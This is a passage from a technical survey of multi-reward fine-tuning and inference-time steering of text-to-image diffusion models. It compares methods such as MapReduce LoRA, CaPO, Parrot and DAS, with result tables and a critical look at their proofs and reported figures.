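All the models start from Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, an open generator that needs only four denoising steps. Training updates a LoRA adapter on 5,000 prompts from Pick-High. The baselines use the same settings, and Ba and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each. Testing uses PartiPrompts, a separate public set of prompts.

They introduce the joint domination rate, the share of images that dominate the base model's image, and the joint collapse rate, the share that the base model's image dominates. If a model were no better than the base and the rewards were unrelated, the domination rate would be 25% for two rewards and about 6% for four. The table's single-reward columns give the percentage of images that beat the base model. The coin-toss row is the average of the four experts.

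| Model | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Domination, ICT and HP | Domination, all four | Collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT expert | 57.0 | 36.8 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 20.6 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| HP expert | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| CLIP expert | 49.0 | 47.1 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| HPS expert | 50.1 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 88.3 | 20.8 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Coin toss among experts | 52.1 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 60.3 | 25.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
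| Weighted sum, equal | 51.1 | 52.1 | 47.4 | 83.0 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.8 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Soup, equal | 50.6 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 81.9 | 27.0 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| Optimal transport | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The ratio 2:3:2:3 gives the weights in the order ICT, HP, CLIP, HPS.

The soup and the weighted sum perform similarly. At equal weights, the soup does slightly better on HP and clearly worse on CLIP. Across the four settings tried for each method, the sums beat the base model on all four rewards for 12.4% to 13.4% of images, and the soups did so for 10.9% to 11.2%. The soup did better overall on three scorers that no model was trained on. The equal soup averaged slightly higher than the base model on an aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward (another preference model), while the equal weighted sum averaged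 lower than the base model on PickScore and ImageReward. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the weighted sum being more closely fitted to the scorers it was trained on.

The soup's win rates are also below the coin toss's on ICT and CLIP, which should not happen if linear mode connectivity holds. Its average score is higher than the coin toss's on CLIP but still lower on ICT. Another soup's result casts doubt on these rows. That soup contains only the ICT and HP adapters, yet it beat the base model on HPS for 83% of images, while the two experts alone did so for 49% and 57%.

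The transport method has the highest domination rates, the lowest collapse rate, and the best average on five of seven scorers, including the three that no model trained on. On ICT and HP together, it leads the HP expert by almost 12 points. The HP expert beat every weighted sum and every soup on both domination rates, but its reported figures are inconsistent. A model that wins on ICT for 52.5% of images and on HP for 90.3% must win on both for at least 42.7%, and the reported figure is 36.2%. Unless the columns come from different checkpoints or treat ties differently, the true lead is at most about five points.

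The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that much of the improvement came from dropping rewards. With the stored fronts and transport but all four rewards kept, the domination rate on all four was 7.4%, below the equal weighted sum. Letting GPT-4o remove HPS and CLIP raised it to 14.9%, and the final stage raised it to 17.1%. Two more baselines used the prompt-specific ceilings without transport and reached 13.7% and 10.8%, hardly better than ordinary sums. No baseline trained on a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, so it is unclear how much transport adds once the rewards are well chosen. The two-reward domination rate also covers only the rewards that the method kept, and the method still lost to the base model on CLIP for most images.

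Ten annotators compared pairs of images for prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and judged prompt fidelity and visual appeal. They preferred the new transport model to the base model in 76.3% of comparisons, to the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum in 79.6%, to the equal soup in 74.2% and to the HP expert in 61.3%. The weighted sum therefore did no better against the transport model than the untuned model did. Ba and colleagues report using 300 prompts, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each probably rests on 93 judgements. With a sample that small, the gap between the weighted sum and the soup could easily be chance.

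### Selecting images and calibrating rewards

*Parrot* (Lee, Li et al., 2024) had already used non-dominated images, but with reinforcement learning and no target. It generates 256 images for a prompt and gives a reward of zero to every image that another in the batch dominates, so only the non-dominated ones shape the update. These made up 20% to 30% of a batch with four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, prompt agreement and the positive emotion an image evokes. More images survive as rewards are added, because an image needs to be best on only one reward. If the rewards were unrelated, about 2% of 256 images would survive with two rewards and 17% with four. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, weighted sums raised the aesthetic score but lowered the emotion score, while Parrot improved all four. Compared with an equal weighted sum trained by another reinforcement-learning method,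 Parrot scored 0.71 against 0.58 on aesthetics and 0.25 against 0.23 on prompt agreement. The full system, which also trains a language model to lengthen the user's prompt, won all four questions in a user study on 100 prompts, but its agreement with the original prompt fell to 0.17, below the base model's 0.23.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different first author named Lee) introduces CaPO, which addresses the scale problem. The base model generates 16 images per prompt, and each image's raw score is replaced by its average probability of beating the other 15. Every reward then runs from 0 to 1 and measures quality relative to what the base model can do for that prompt, which also accounts for the rewards' differing ceilings. CaPO pairs an image from the upper Pareto front with one from the lower front (the images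 that dominate no others), and trains the model to prefer the first by a margin equal to the difference in their average calibrated rewards. On Stable Diffusion XL, CaPO beat the base model in 61.2% of comparisons for human preference and 79.2% for aesthetics. Choosing the pairs by summed rewards gave 61.2% and 75.0%, and a soup of three experts gave 59.4% and 77.6%. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the soup was slightly ahead of the summed rewards on both human preference and prompt agreement, so neither approach clearly wins here either. Human raters preferred CaPO's images to those of the two base models by smaller margins, in 54.5% and 53.5% of comparisons.

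All three methods produce one network with one balance between the rewards, which the user cannot change after training. Ba and colleagues do not choose weights by hand, but the stored fronts, the distances in reward space and the decisions to drop HPS and CLIP still set the balance. CaPO sets it by averaging the calibrated rewards equally. Parrot is a partial exception because it trains with a short marker in the prompt for each reward. By including one or several markers when generating, the user can choose which rewards to favour, but not by how much. In a test on animal prompts, the marker for prompt agreement gave higher agreement, the one for aesthetics gave better-looking images, and using both gave a balance between them.

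## Merging tuned models repeatedly during training

A rewarded soup averages its experts once, after each has finished training on its own reward. By then the experts' weights can be far apart, and the error from averaging them grows with the square of the distance between them. *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages several times during training and restarts every expert from the latest average.

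Suppose the experts would end a single long run a distance d apart. Splitting the run into K rounds leaves them only about d/K apart at each merge. Each merge then has an error of about d²/K², and all K together have an error of about d²/K. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the errors add up.

### The training loop

Each round begins with the Map phase, which trains one LoRA adapter per reward on top of a shared frozen network. Training uses Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier with weighted sums, but here each adapter has a single reward. The Reduce phase averages the adapters, adds the average to the frozen weights and resets every adapter to zero. The next round starts from this merged network and keeps it frozen. All rewards are weighted equally unless the developer chooses otherwise.

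The image experiments use three rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the objects in the prompt, with the right number, colours and positions. OCR measures how accurately text-recognition software reads the requested words in the picture, and PickScore is the preference model from earlier sections. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the first round is a full training run of 4,100 steps for GenEval, 4,500 for PickScore and 1,600 for OCR. The three later rounds take 900 to 1,400 steps per expert.

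The pseudocode averages the adapters' parameters, which, taken literally, means averaging the A and B matrices separately and producing the cross terms described earlier. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used exact averaging for one soup of FLUX.2 adapters and factor-by-factor averaging for another. Both soups improved on the adapters they combined, so the choice may matter little.

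Repeated merging also weakens the KL penalty, because each round measures divergence from the latest merged network instead of the original base model. If every round reached its target and averaging combined the rewards perfectly, each round would multiply an image's probability by exp(r_w/α), up to rescaling. After K rounds the factor would be exp(K·r_w/α), which is the target for a single run with KL strength α/K. Four merges would therefore allow a tilt four times as strong as that of a one-shot soup with the same α. Chen and colleagues do not report how far the merged models are from the original base, so part of their lead in reward may come from this weaker penalty.

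### Where repeated averaging settles

Chen and colleagues describe each round as a proximal step, which improves a reward while charging for distance from the starting point. Expert i starts from the merged weights θᵏ and moves to

θ_iᵏ = the θ that maximises f_i(θ) − ‖θ − θᵏ‖²/(2η)

Here f_i(θ) is the average score on reward i, and a larger step size η weakens the penalty on distance. This penalty stands in for GRPO's KL penalty and capped updates, and a longer round corresponds to a larger η. The next merged network is the average of the θ_iᵏ. According to Chen and colleagues, repeating this converges to a network that maximises the average reward F = (f₁ + … + f_n)/n, and the gap to the maximum shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. A one-shot soup gets only one such reduction because it merges once.

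The argument assumes that the rewards are smooth, meaning that their gradients change gradually as the weights change. This is plausible even for a pass-or-fail score such as GenEval, because f_i averages the score over many random images, so a small change in the weights should change the pass rate only slightly.

The other assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ·(F* − F(θ)), for some μ > 0

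F* is the highest average reward. The further F lies below F*, the steeper its slope has to be, which rules out plateaus and lesser peaks where training could get stuck. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows that gradient methods then close the gap at a geometric rate, even without convexity. Chen and colleagues assume the condition only near the path that training follows, and they do not test it. Their supplement suggests that some merges perform poorly because the reward landscape is highly non-convex and the merged models lie in different basins, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption.

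The proof also has gaps even under these assumptions. It requires that a step never move two starting points further apart, but smoothness does not guarantee this. For example, with the smooth objective f(θ) = θ²/2 and η = 0.5, the proximal step moves θ to 2θ, doubling the distance between any two starting points.

A more serious problem is that the process generally stops at weights that don't maximize F. Setting the gradient to zero in the proximal step gives θ_i = θ + η∇f_i(θ_i), so the average stops moving when the gradients ∇f_i(θ_i) add up to zero. But each of these gradients is evaluated at a different expert's weights, whereas at the maximum of F the gradients have to cancel at the same weights. Chen and colleagues treat the two conditions as the same, though Pathak and Wainwright (2020) had already proved in *FedSplit* that they generally differ. They studied FedProx, which uses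 the same steps to train one model on data held on many separate devices, and showed that it settles at the optimum of smoothed versions of the objectives. The two optima do coincide if all the objectives peak at the same weights, but in that case there is no trade-off to make.

The two-weight example from the section on interpolation shows how large the difference can be. The soup is at (0.5, 0.5), and the best single network is at (0.8, 0.2). Repeated merging settles at x = (4 + 8η)/(5 + 16η) and y = 1 − x, where the two rewards are equal.

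| Step size η | Final weights (x, y) | Each reward | Share of the starting distance left after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.79, 0.21) | −0.80 | 83% |
| 0.1 | (0.73, 0.27) | −0.83 | 23% |
| 0.5 | (0.62, 0.38) | −0.97 | 1.5% |
| 1 | (0.57, 0.43) | −1.06 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited (fully trained experts) | (0.50, 0.50) | −1.25 | 0% |

Short rounds end up near the best network but need many merges, while long rounds quickly reach a point not much better than the soup. *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021) proves that, for convex objectives, a running average of the merged models reaches the true optimum if the step size shrinks at the right rate. Chen and colleagues do not shorten their rounds steadily. On Stable Diffusion the rounds stay about the same length after the first, and on the other image model tested, some get longer again. The theory of Chen and colleagues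 therefore gives a reason to expect repeated merging to beat a single merge, but does not guarantee that the result is Pareto-optimal.

### Experts, joint training and one-shot soups on images

Chen and colleagues tested the method with four merges on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on FLUX.1-dev, another open generator. They compared it with the three experts, a soup of those experts, and two forms of joint training. MORL-D trains one model on a mixture of the three prompt sets and scores each image only on the reward for its prompt set. MORL-DR also averages PickScore into the reward for GenEval and OCR prompts. Neither uses a weighted sum of all three rewards on every prompt, because GenEval needs prompts in a fixed format and OCR needs prompts that ask for text.

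| Model | GenEval (SD 3.5 M) | PickScore (SD 3.5 M) | OCR (SD 3.5 M) | GenEval (FLUX) | PickScore (FLUX) | OCR (FLUX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.68 | 21.784 | 0.601 | 0.67 | 22.006 | 0.573 |
| GenEval expert | 0.93 | 21.852 | 0.654 | 0.90 | 22.057 | 0.692 |
| PickScore expert | 0.76 | 23.359 | 0.716 | 0.70 | 23.566 | 0.723 |
| OCR expert | 0.68 | 21.800 | 0.934 | 0.68 | 21.997 | 0.971 |
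| Coin toss among experts (calculated) | 0.79 | 22.337 | 0.768 | 0.76 | 22.540 | 0.795 |
| One-shot soup | 0.79 | 22.276 | 0.805 | 0.77 | 22.503 | 0.868 |
| MORL-D | 0.91 | 22.067 | 0.942 | 0.88 | 22.026 | 0.932 |
| MORL-DR | 0.67 | 21.834 | 0.641 | 0.88 | 22.112 | 0.952 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.552 | 0.923 | 0.89 | 22.951 | 0.957 |

MapReduce LoRA beats the soup on all three rewards on both models. It also dominates both versions of joint training on FLUX. On Stable Diffusion, MORL-D is slightly ahead on GenEval and OCR but keeps only 18% of the PickScore expert's gain over the base model, compared with 49% for MapReduce LoRA. MORL-D's PickScore gains stayed small in all ten mixtures of the prompt sets that Chen and colleagues tried. MORL-DR ended close to the base model on Stable Diffusion but worked on FLUX, so its failure probably had more to do with that training run than with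 joint training.

The experts interfered with one another very little. The PickScore expert on Stable Diffusion even raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76. This depends on the training details, since *Flow-OPD* (2026), which trains one expert per reward and then distils them into a single model, reports a GenEval score of only 0.51 for its own PickScore expert. The problem in Chen and colleagues' experiments is that averaging dilutes each expert's gain.

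The table compares one merge with several, but the adapters merged several times also trained for longer. On Stable Diffusion, the soup's adapters trained for 10,200 steps in total and MapReduce LoRA's for 20,200. On FLUX, the totals were 5,200 and 17,450. A separate test on Stable Diffusion kept the total number of steps fixed and split it into 1, 4 or 10 rounds. Ten merges beat one by 11.8% on GenEval, 1.6% on PickScore and 10.7% on OCR. They beat four merges by only 1.1%, 0.6% and 0.03%, so most of the benefit came from the first few. This test is the best evidence that merging repeatedly helps in its own right, although the looser KL penalty applies here too.

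MapReduce LoRA shows little sign of over-optimisation on metrics that no adapter was trained on. On Stable Diffusion, it raised VQAScore (prompt agreement) from 0.861 to 0.885, MPS (human preference) from 11.68 to 12.25 and VILA (aesthetics) from 6.034 to 6.266. On FLUX, it lowered VILA slightly, from 6.629 to 6.572, while the PickScore expert lowered it to 5.514. Chen and colleagues also report that the PickScore expert drifts towards a narrow style and the OCR expert towards ever larger lettering, and that merging reduces both effects.

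They later added VQAScore and MPS, for five rewards in total, and merged the models three times. GenEval rose 22% over the base model, PickScore 3% and OCR 44%, compared with about 29%, 3.5% and 51% after three merges with three rewards. They calculate that training with five rewards takes 1.66 times as many steps to match the three-reward results.

### Checking the merges against the straight line

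The supplement lists scores for many merging coefficients after each of the first three merges. The equal-coefficient row at "Merge 1" exactly matches the scores of the one-shot soup, so "Merge 1" is the rewarded soup and only "Merge 2" and "Merge 3" show MapReduce LoRA. Rows with a coefficient of 1 on one reward and 0 on the others are single experts, which at "Merge 2" and "Merge 3" started from the previous merged network, not the original base.

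The straight-line baseline for each round is the average of the three experts' scores. The table shows how far the equally weighted merge scores above (+) or below (−) this baseline.

| Model and merge | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 M, merge 1 (one-shot soup) | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| SD 3.5 M, merge 2 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| SD 3.5 M, merge 3 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
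| FLUX, merge 1 (one-shot soup) | +0.01 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| FLUX, merge 2 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| FLUX, merge 3 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The one-shot soups fall below the line on PickScore, so linear mode connectivity does not hold for them on every reward. They are still slightly better than choosing between the tuned models at random. On Stable Diffusion, a random choice with odds set to match the soup on GenEval and PickScore would score about 0.77 on OCR, against the soup's 0.805. From the second merge onwards, the merged models are above the line on every reward, as expected from the argument about distance. Many of the margins are small, though. GenEval has 553 test cases, so a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.017.

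These soups are much weaker than the adapter mix of Prabhudesai and colleagues, which kept well over half of each expert's advantage. When Chen and colleagues averaged only the GenEval and PickScore experts on Stable Diffusion, the soup kept 46% of the PickScore expert's advantage, less than the half that a coin toss between the two experts would keep. After three merges, it kept 57%.

*FlowMap-OPD* (Li, Wan and Zhu, 2026) found similar weaknesses in one-shot merges of three experts for FLUX.1-lite, a smaller model that samples in a few steps. The plain average kept 70% of the GenEval expert's gain, 61% of the OCR expert's and 54% of the PickScore expert's. Adding the adapters at full strength did worse on all three. TIES, a merging rule that resolves sign conflicts between updates, did better than the average on GenEval but slightly worse on OCR and PickScore.

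*Bone Soups* (2025) takes a different approach to the same weakness by training its starting models on blends of the rewards before merging them. Its experiments are on language tasks such as summarisation, where Chen and colleagues' method scored higher on both rewards, so they offer no direct evidence about images.

Later work suggests that MapReduce LoRA's models fall some way short of the Pareto front. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DiffusionOPD, which trains one student network to imitate a different expert for each kind of prompt, using noisy images that the student produces. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the student scored 0.945 on GenEval, 0.930 on OCR and 23.68 on PickScore. The three experts scored 0.946, 0.924 and 23.30, so the student matched or beat them on everything except GenEval, where it was 0.001 behind. MapReduce LoRA's PickScore was 22.55.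 The OCR scores are not directly comparable, because the base model scored 0.529 in Wang and colleagues' test and 0.601 in Chen and colleagues', but the base PickScores are nearly identical. The student's high scores do not reflect its tendency to add unwanted text. On prompts that did not ask for text, it wrote words from the prompt into 218 images, compared with 21 for the base model.

### Video

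For HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, the rewards are visual quality and motion quality. Chen and colleagues scored four videos for each of 1,024 prompts.

| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.25 | 0.95 |
| Visual-quality expert | 4.37 | 1.20 |
| Motion-quality expert | 3.80 | 1.66 |
| One-shot soup | 4.13 | 1.43 |
| MapReduce LoRA, three merges | 4.81 | 1.81 |

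The merged model beats both experts on their own rewards, whereas neither image model's merge beat the experts on every reward. But the experts had trained for only about 200 steps each, while the adapters in MapReduce LoRA trained for about 450 steps per reward. The two rewards also help each other, since the motion-quality expert improved visual quality as well. The soup and the final merge each score close to the straight line between their own experts' scores. Choosing between the third round's experts at random, with equal probability, would give average scores of 4.81 and 1.80. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from longer training on two compatible rewards, and little from the final merge.

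### What a user can still adjust

Folding a merge into the base model fixes the merge coefficients. Later adapters train on top of the merged weights, so changing an early coefficient requires repeating every round after it. A user can reweight only the last round's adapters, and only if the developer keeps them as separate files.

Repeated merging narrows the range of possible trade-offs. With the original experts on Stable Diffusion, a user can choose OCR scores from 0.658 to 0.934. At the third merge the range is 0.850 to 0.954, because even the GenEval adapter alone is now applied to a base that has learned to write text. The same is true of the two-reward fronts that Chen and colleagues plot for later merges, since setting the OCR coefficient to zero removes only the last OCR adapter, not the OCR training already merged into the base.

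The narrower range can be worth accepting. The PickScore adapter from the third round scores 23.243 on PickScore, slightly below the original expert's 23.359, but it raises GenEval from 0.76 to 0.82 and OCR from 0.716 to 0.850. On FLUX, the third-round PickScore adapter scores higher than the original expert, 23.902 to 23.566. But the narrower range makes it harder for users to avoid the prominent lettering that OCR training encourages if they dislike it.

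Chen and colleagues also introduce a control called reward-aware token embeddings (RaTE). A token embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word or part of a word inside the text encoder. RaTE learns an embedding for one invented word per reward. During training, an expert generates an image from a prompt, and the program adds noise to that image. The base model, without any adapter, gets the same prompt with the invented word at the end and has to predict the velocity that leads back to the expert's image. Training changes only the embedding, not the base model's weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has three text encoders, so it needs three embeddings per reward. Training the tokens takes about 16% as much compute as MapReduce LoRA.

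The tokens capture only a small part of what the experts learned. On the untuned model, the GenEval token raises GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76, about a third of the expert's gain. The PickScore token recovers about 17% of its expert's gain and the OCR token 7%. Using all three together gives GenEval scores from 0.72 to 0.76, depending on their order. Repeating a token does not reliably strengthen its effect. GenEval rises to 0.78 with two copies and stays there with ten, while PickScore falls slightly with each increase. Users can therefore choose which rewards to emphasise, but not precisely how much.

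Adding RaTE to the merged Stable Diffusion model raises GenEval from 0.90 to 0.92, PickScore from 22.552 to 22.777 and OCR from 0.923 to 0.936. If each test used the token for its own reward, as the description of the method suggests, these gains come from three settings rather than one setting that balances all three rewards. VILA rises from 6.266 to 7.238, while VQAScore drops slightly, from 0.885 to 0.877. The tokens do not work reliably on FLUX, which processes text and image together in one sequence, so a changed embedding disturbs both. On that model, only the last round's adapters remain as a control.

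## Steering an untuned model with a sum of rewards

Repeated merging leaves users little to adjust. Steering avoids this problem because it applies the reward weights only during sampling, through reward gradients, selection among several partially denoised images, or both.

### Adding reward gradients to each step

An ordinary sampling step computes a centre μ(x_t) from the current noisy image and adds fresh noise of size s_t. Guidance shifts the centre towards higher reward. For small steps the ideal shift is s_t²·∇log h_t(x_t), with the same h_t as before, the average potential over the finished images that x_t could become. Since h_t is out of reach, guidance scores the denoised estimate instead:

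x_{t−1} = μ(x_t) + (s_t²/α)·Σ w_i ∇r_i(x̂₀(x_t)) + s_t·ε

The gradients are taken with respect to x_t. Each step runs as follows:

1. Run the generator on x_t to get the denoised estimate x̂₀ and the centre μ.
2. Decode x̂₀ into pixels and score it with every reward model.
3. Multiply each score by its reward weight and add the results.
4. Trace the gradient of the sum back through the reward models, the decoder and the generator to x_t.
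5. Shift μ by s_t²/α times that gradient and add the noise.

A second reward requires computing one more score and one more gradient through its own reward model. The compute-intensive backward pass through the generator runs only once, for the summed reward.

Rewards simply add up in this scheme, but in the exact correction they do not. For a weak tilt,

log h_t ≈ E[r_w]/α + Var(r_w)/(2α²)

where the mean and variance run over the finished images that x_t could become. With two rewards, the variance contains the term 2w₁w₂·Cov(r₁, r₂), which is positive when images that do well on one reward also do well on the other. Guidance drops this term, so it ignores how the rewards vary together.

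Guidance also replaces the average reward of the finished images with the reward of their average. In the earlier one-pixel example, with a noisy value of 0.5 and noise of size 1, the denoised estimate was a grey of 0.46. Suppose the reward is the square of the pixel value, a crude measure of contrast. Black and white both score 1, so the exact correction is zero. But the grey estimate scores only 0.21, and the gradient of that score with respect to the noisy value is 0.73, so guidance pushes the pixel towards white even though white scores no higher than black. *Simple Approximation and Derivative Free Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes more generally that guidance does not necessarily produce the reward-tilted distribution.

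### Selecting among several partial images

Particle methods need only the rewards' scores. They are forms of sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that moves a population of samples towards a target distribution in stages. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, describe a general version called Feynman-Kac steering. Its potentials must multiply, along a particle's whole path, to exp(r_w(x₀)/α). One choice is the difference potential:

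G_t = exp((r_w(x̂₀(x_t)) − r_w(x̂₀(x_{t+1})))/α)

Multiplying these along a path cancels every score except the final one and the one at pure noise, which is nearly the same for all particles. G_t splits into one factor per reward, exp(w₁Δr₁/α) × exp(w₂Δr₂/α), where Δr_i is the change in the predicted reward i. The procedure is:

1. Draw N noise images.
2. Take several ordinary denoising steps with each of them.
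3. Score every particle's denoised estimate with every reward model and multiply the potentials.
4. Draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to these products.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the images are finished, then return all of them or the one with the highest reward.

Copies of a particle diverge only because later steps add new noise. *GLASS Flows* (2025) points out that most deployed models sample deterministically for efficiency, and that the need for random steps makes these steering methods slower and weaker.

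The results converge to the reward-tilted target p* as the number of particles grows, but fall short of it when there are few. In the toy case with images A, B and C, the target at α = 0.1 gives the compromise image C a probability of 79%. Drawing four finished images from the base model and picking one with probability proportional to its potential yields C 65% of the time. Drawing 16 yields it 76% of the time.

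Selection can also move the output distribution only a limited distance from the base model. Picking one of N independent samples multiplies an image's probability by at most N, so the KL divergence from the base model is at most log N, which is 1.4 for four particles and 2.8 for 16. Each further round of resampling can add at most the same amount. If only 5% of the base model's images satisfy both rewards, four samples contain no such image 81% of the time, so selection cannot return one.

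Singhal and colleagues tested steering with four particles on several versions of Stable Diffusion, using ImageReward as the reward and α = 0.1. They resampled at five of the 100 denoising steps and reported the particle with the highest reward. They compared this with best-of-four, which generates four independent images and keeps the best.

| Model | GenEval: base | GenEval: best of four | GenEval: steered | ImageReward: base | ImageReward: best of four | ImageReward: steered |
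|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.234 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.187 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.372 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.871 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

Steering scores highest in every comparison, but best-of-four achieves 77% to 97% of its GenEval gain and 77% to 85% of its ImageReward gain. Resampling during generation adds little to choosing the best image at the end, at least with four particles and an unguided base model.

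Guidance can steer particles toward images that the base model rarely makes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance with a single particle raised ImageReward to 0.668 and took 20 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the base model. Four unguided particles reached 0.898 in 8.1 seconds, and four guided ones reached 1.290 in 55 seconds. The two four-particle runs had similar GenEval scores, 0.54 without guidance and 0.56 with it.

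The image experiments in the main text steer with one reward at a time. They come closest to combining criteria when they steer models already tuned on human preferences. Steering the preference-tuned SDXL with ImageReward gave higher GenEval (0.676 against 0.649) and HPS (0.317 against 0.302) scores than steering plain SDXL. But it gave a lower ImageReward score (1.198 against 1.298), so the preference tuning appears to have lowered the reward used for steering.

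### How a second reward changes the selection

The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weight is spread over the particles. If W₁, …, W_N are the weights, scaled to sum to one, it is

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + … + W_N²)

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. Suppose four particles have log-weights (0, 0, 1, 1) from one reward, with the factor w₁/α already included. The third and fourth particles then each have e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of the first or second, and the ESS is about 3.3. Adding a second reward means adding its log-weights to these.

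| Second reward | Its log-weights | Summed log-weights | ESS | Largest share held by one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3.3 | 37% |
| Agrees with the first | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 2.5 | 44% |
| Unrelated to the first | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 2) | 2.7 | 53% |
| Opposes the first | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.0 | 25% |

When the rewards agree, selection becomes sharper and diversity falls faster. When they are unrelated, the fourth particle, which is good on both, gets more than half the weight. When they oppose each other, all four particles have the same total reward, so their weights are equal and resampling favors none of them. This is correct for the summed reward, but each particle is good on only one criterion, so there is no compromise to select.

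A high ESS can therefore mean either that all the particles are good or that the rewards have cancelled out. Many particle methods resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold, so opposing rewards can prevent selection for long stretches of the sampling.

Making the reward weights sum to one also weakens the selection. If the first reward's weight drops from 1 to 0.5 to make room for an unrelated second reward, the summed log-weights become (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1) and the ESS rises from 3.3 for the first reward alone to 3.6. Developers who add rewards while holding α fixed can expect weaker pressure on each one.

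### Guided particles with tempering

Kim, Kim and Park combine guidance with particles in a method they call DAS, for Diffusion Alignment as Sampling, and test it on two rewards at once. They describe it in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization* (2025). Its main addition is tempering, which phases the reward in gradually. At each noise level, the particles aim for

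π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t)·exp(τ_t·r_w(x̂₀(x_t))/α)

where τ_t grows from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. After k of the 100 steps, τ is 1.008^k − 1, capped at 1. It is 0.08 after ten steps and 0.49 after 50, and it reaches 1 shortly before the 90th. The denoised estimates are least reliable early on, so they then have the least influence.

Each step first moves every particle by gradient guidance, with the gradient multiplied by τ. It then multiplies the particle's weight by two factors:

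(p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t)) × exp((τ_{t−1}·r_w(x̂₀(x_{t−1})) − τ_t·r_w(x̂₀(x_t)))/α)

Here p is the probability of the step under the base model and m is its probability under the guided sampler. The first factor lowers the weight of particles whose step was likely under the guided sampler but unlikely under the base model. The second raises the weight if the predicted reward has increased. If the ESS is below a threshold, the algorithm resamples the particles and resets their weights before the next step.

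The first factor penalizes guidance. Suppose guidance shifts the centre by g times the standard deviation of the noise, and the particle lands exactly on the new centre. Its weight is then multiplied by exp(−g²/2). Leaving tempering aside, the predicted reward has to rise by at least αg²/2 for the particle to keep its weight. Guidance that follows a spurious gradient, as in the one-pixel example, produces no lasting gain in reward, so the particle loses weight.

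Kim and colleagues prove that DAS converges to the exact target as the number of particles grows, if the reward and its gradient are bounded. They also prove that tempering never worsens an upper bound on the sampling error. This second result is only weak support for tempering, because the bound contains a factor of at least exp(2R/α) when τ reaches 1 before the last step, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 10 and α = 0.005, that factor is exp(4000), which makes the bound too loose to be useful for 16 particles.

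The experiments are more convincing. Without tempering, steering with an aesthetic score over-optimised that score even with 32 particles, and the images scored low on ImageReward, which was not used for steering. With tempering, steering with four or eight particles produced images that scored well on both and stayed closer to the region of latent codes that the generator was trained on.

### The test with two rewards

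Kim and colleagues combined an aesthetic predictor with CLIPScore, a measure of prompt agreement:

r_w = w·Aesthetic + (1 − w)·20·CLIPScore

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven values of w from 0 to 1, α = 0.005 and, by default, 16 particles. Prompts came from a public human-preference dataset. Some baselines were soups of LoRA experts tuned with either DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method, or AlignProp, the reward backpropagation method of Prabhudesai and colleagues. The other baseline was a model fine-tuned on the weighted sum at w = 0.5.

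According to Kim and colleagues, DAS reached a better front than the soups, and weighted-sum fine-tuning did not push the front of the tuned models outwards. They report this only as a plot of the two rewards, without a table or a hypervolume, so it is hard to say how large the lead is. In their images for the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS consistently included the dog when the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the soups left it out of some images.

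The comparison favours DAS in two ways. First, DAS uses 16 candidates per prompt, while the soups generate one image with the compute of ordinary sampling. Picking the best of 16 soup images by the same combined reward would have been fairer. Second, the soups were made from heavily tuned experts. AlignProp mostly collapsed into unrecognisable images by the end of training, even with a KL penalty, and Kim and colleagues used checkpoints from before the collapse. Soups should work best with lightly tuned experts, so these were probably not the strongest soups available.

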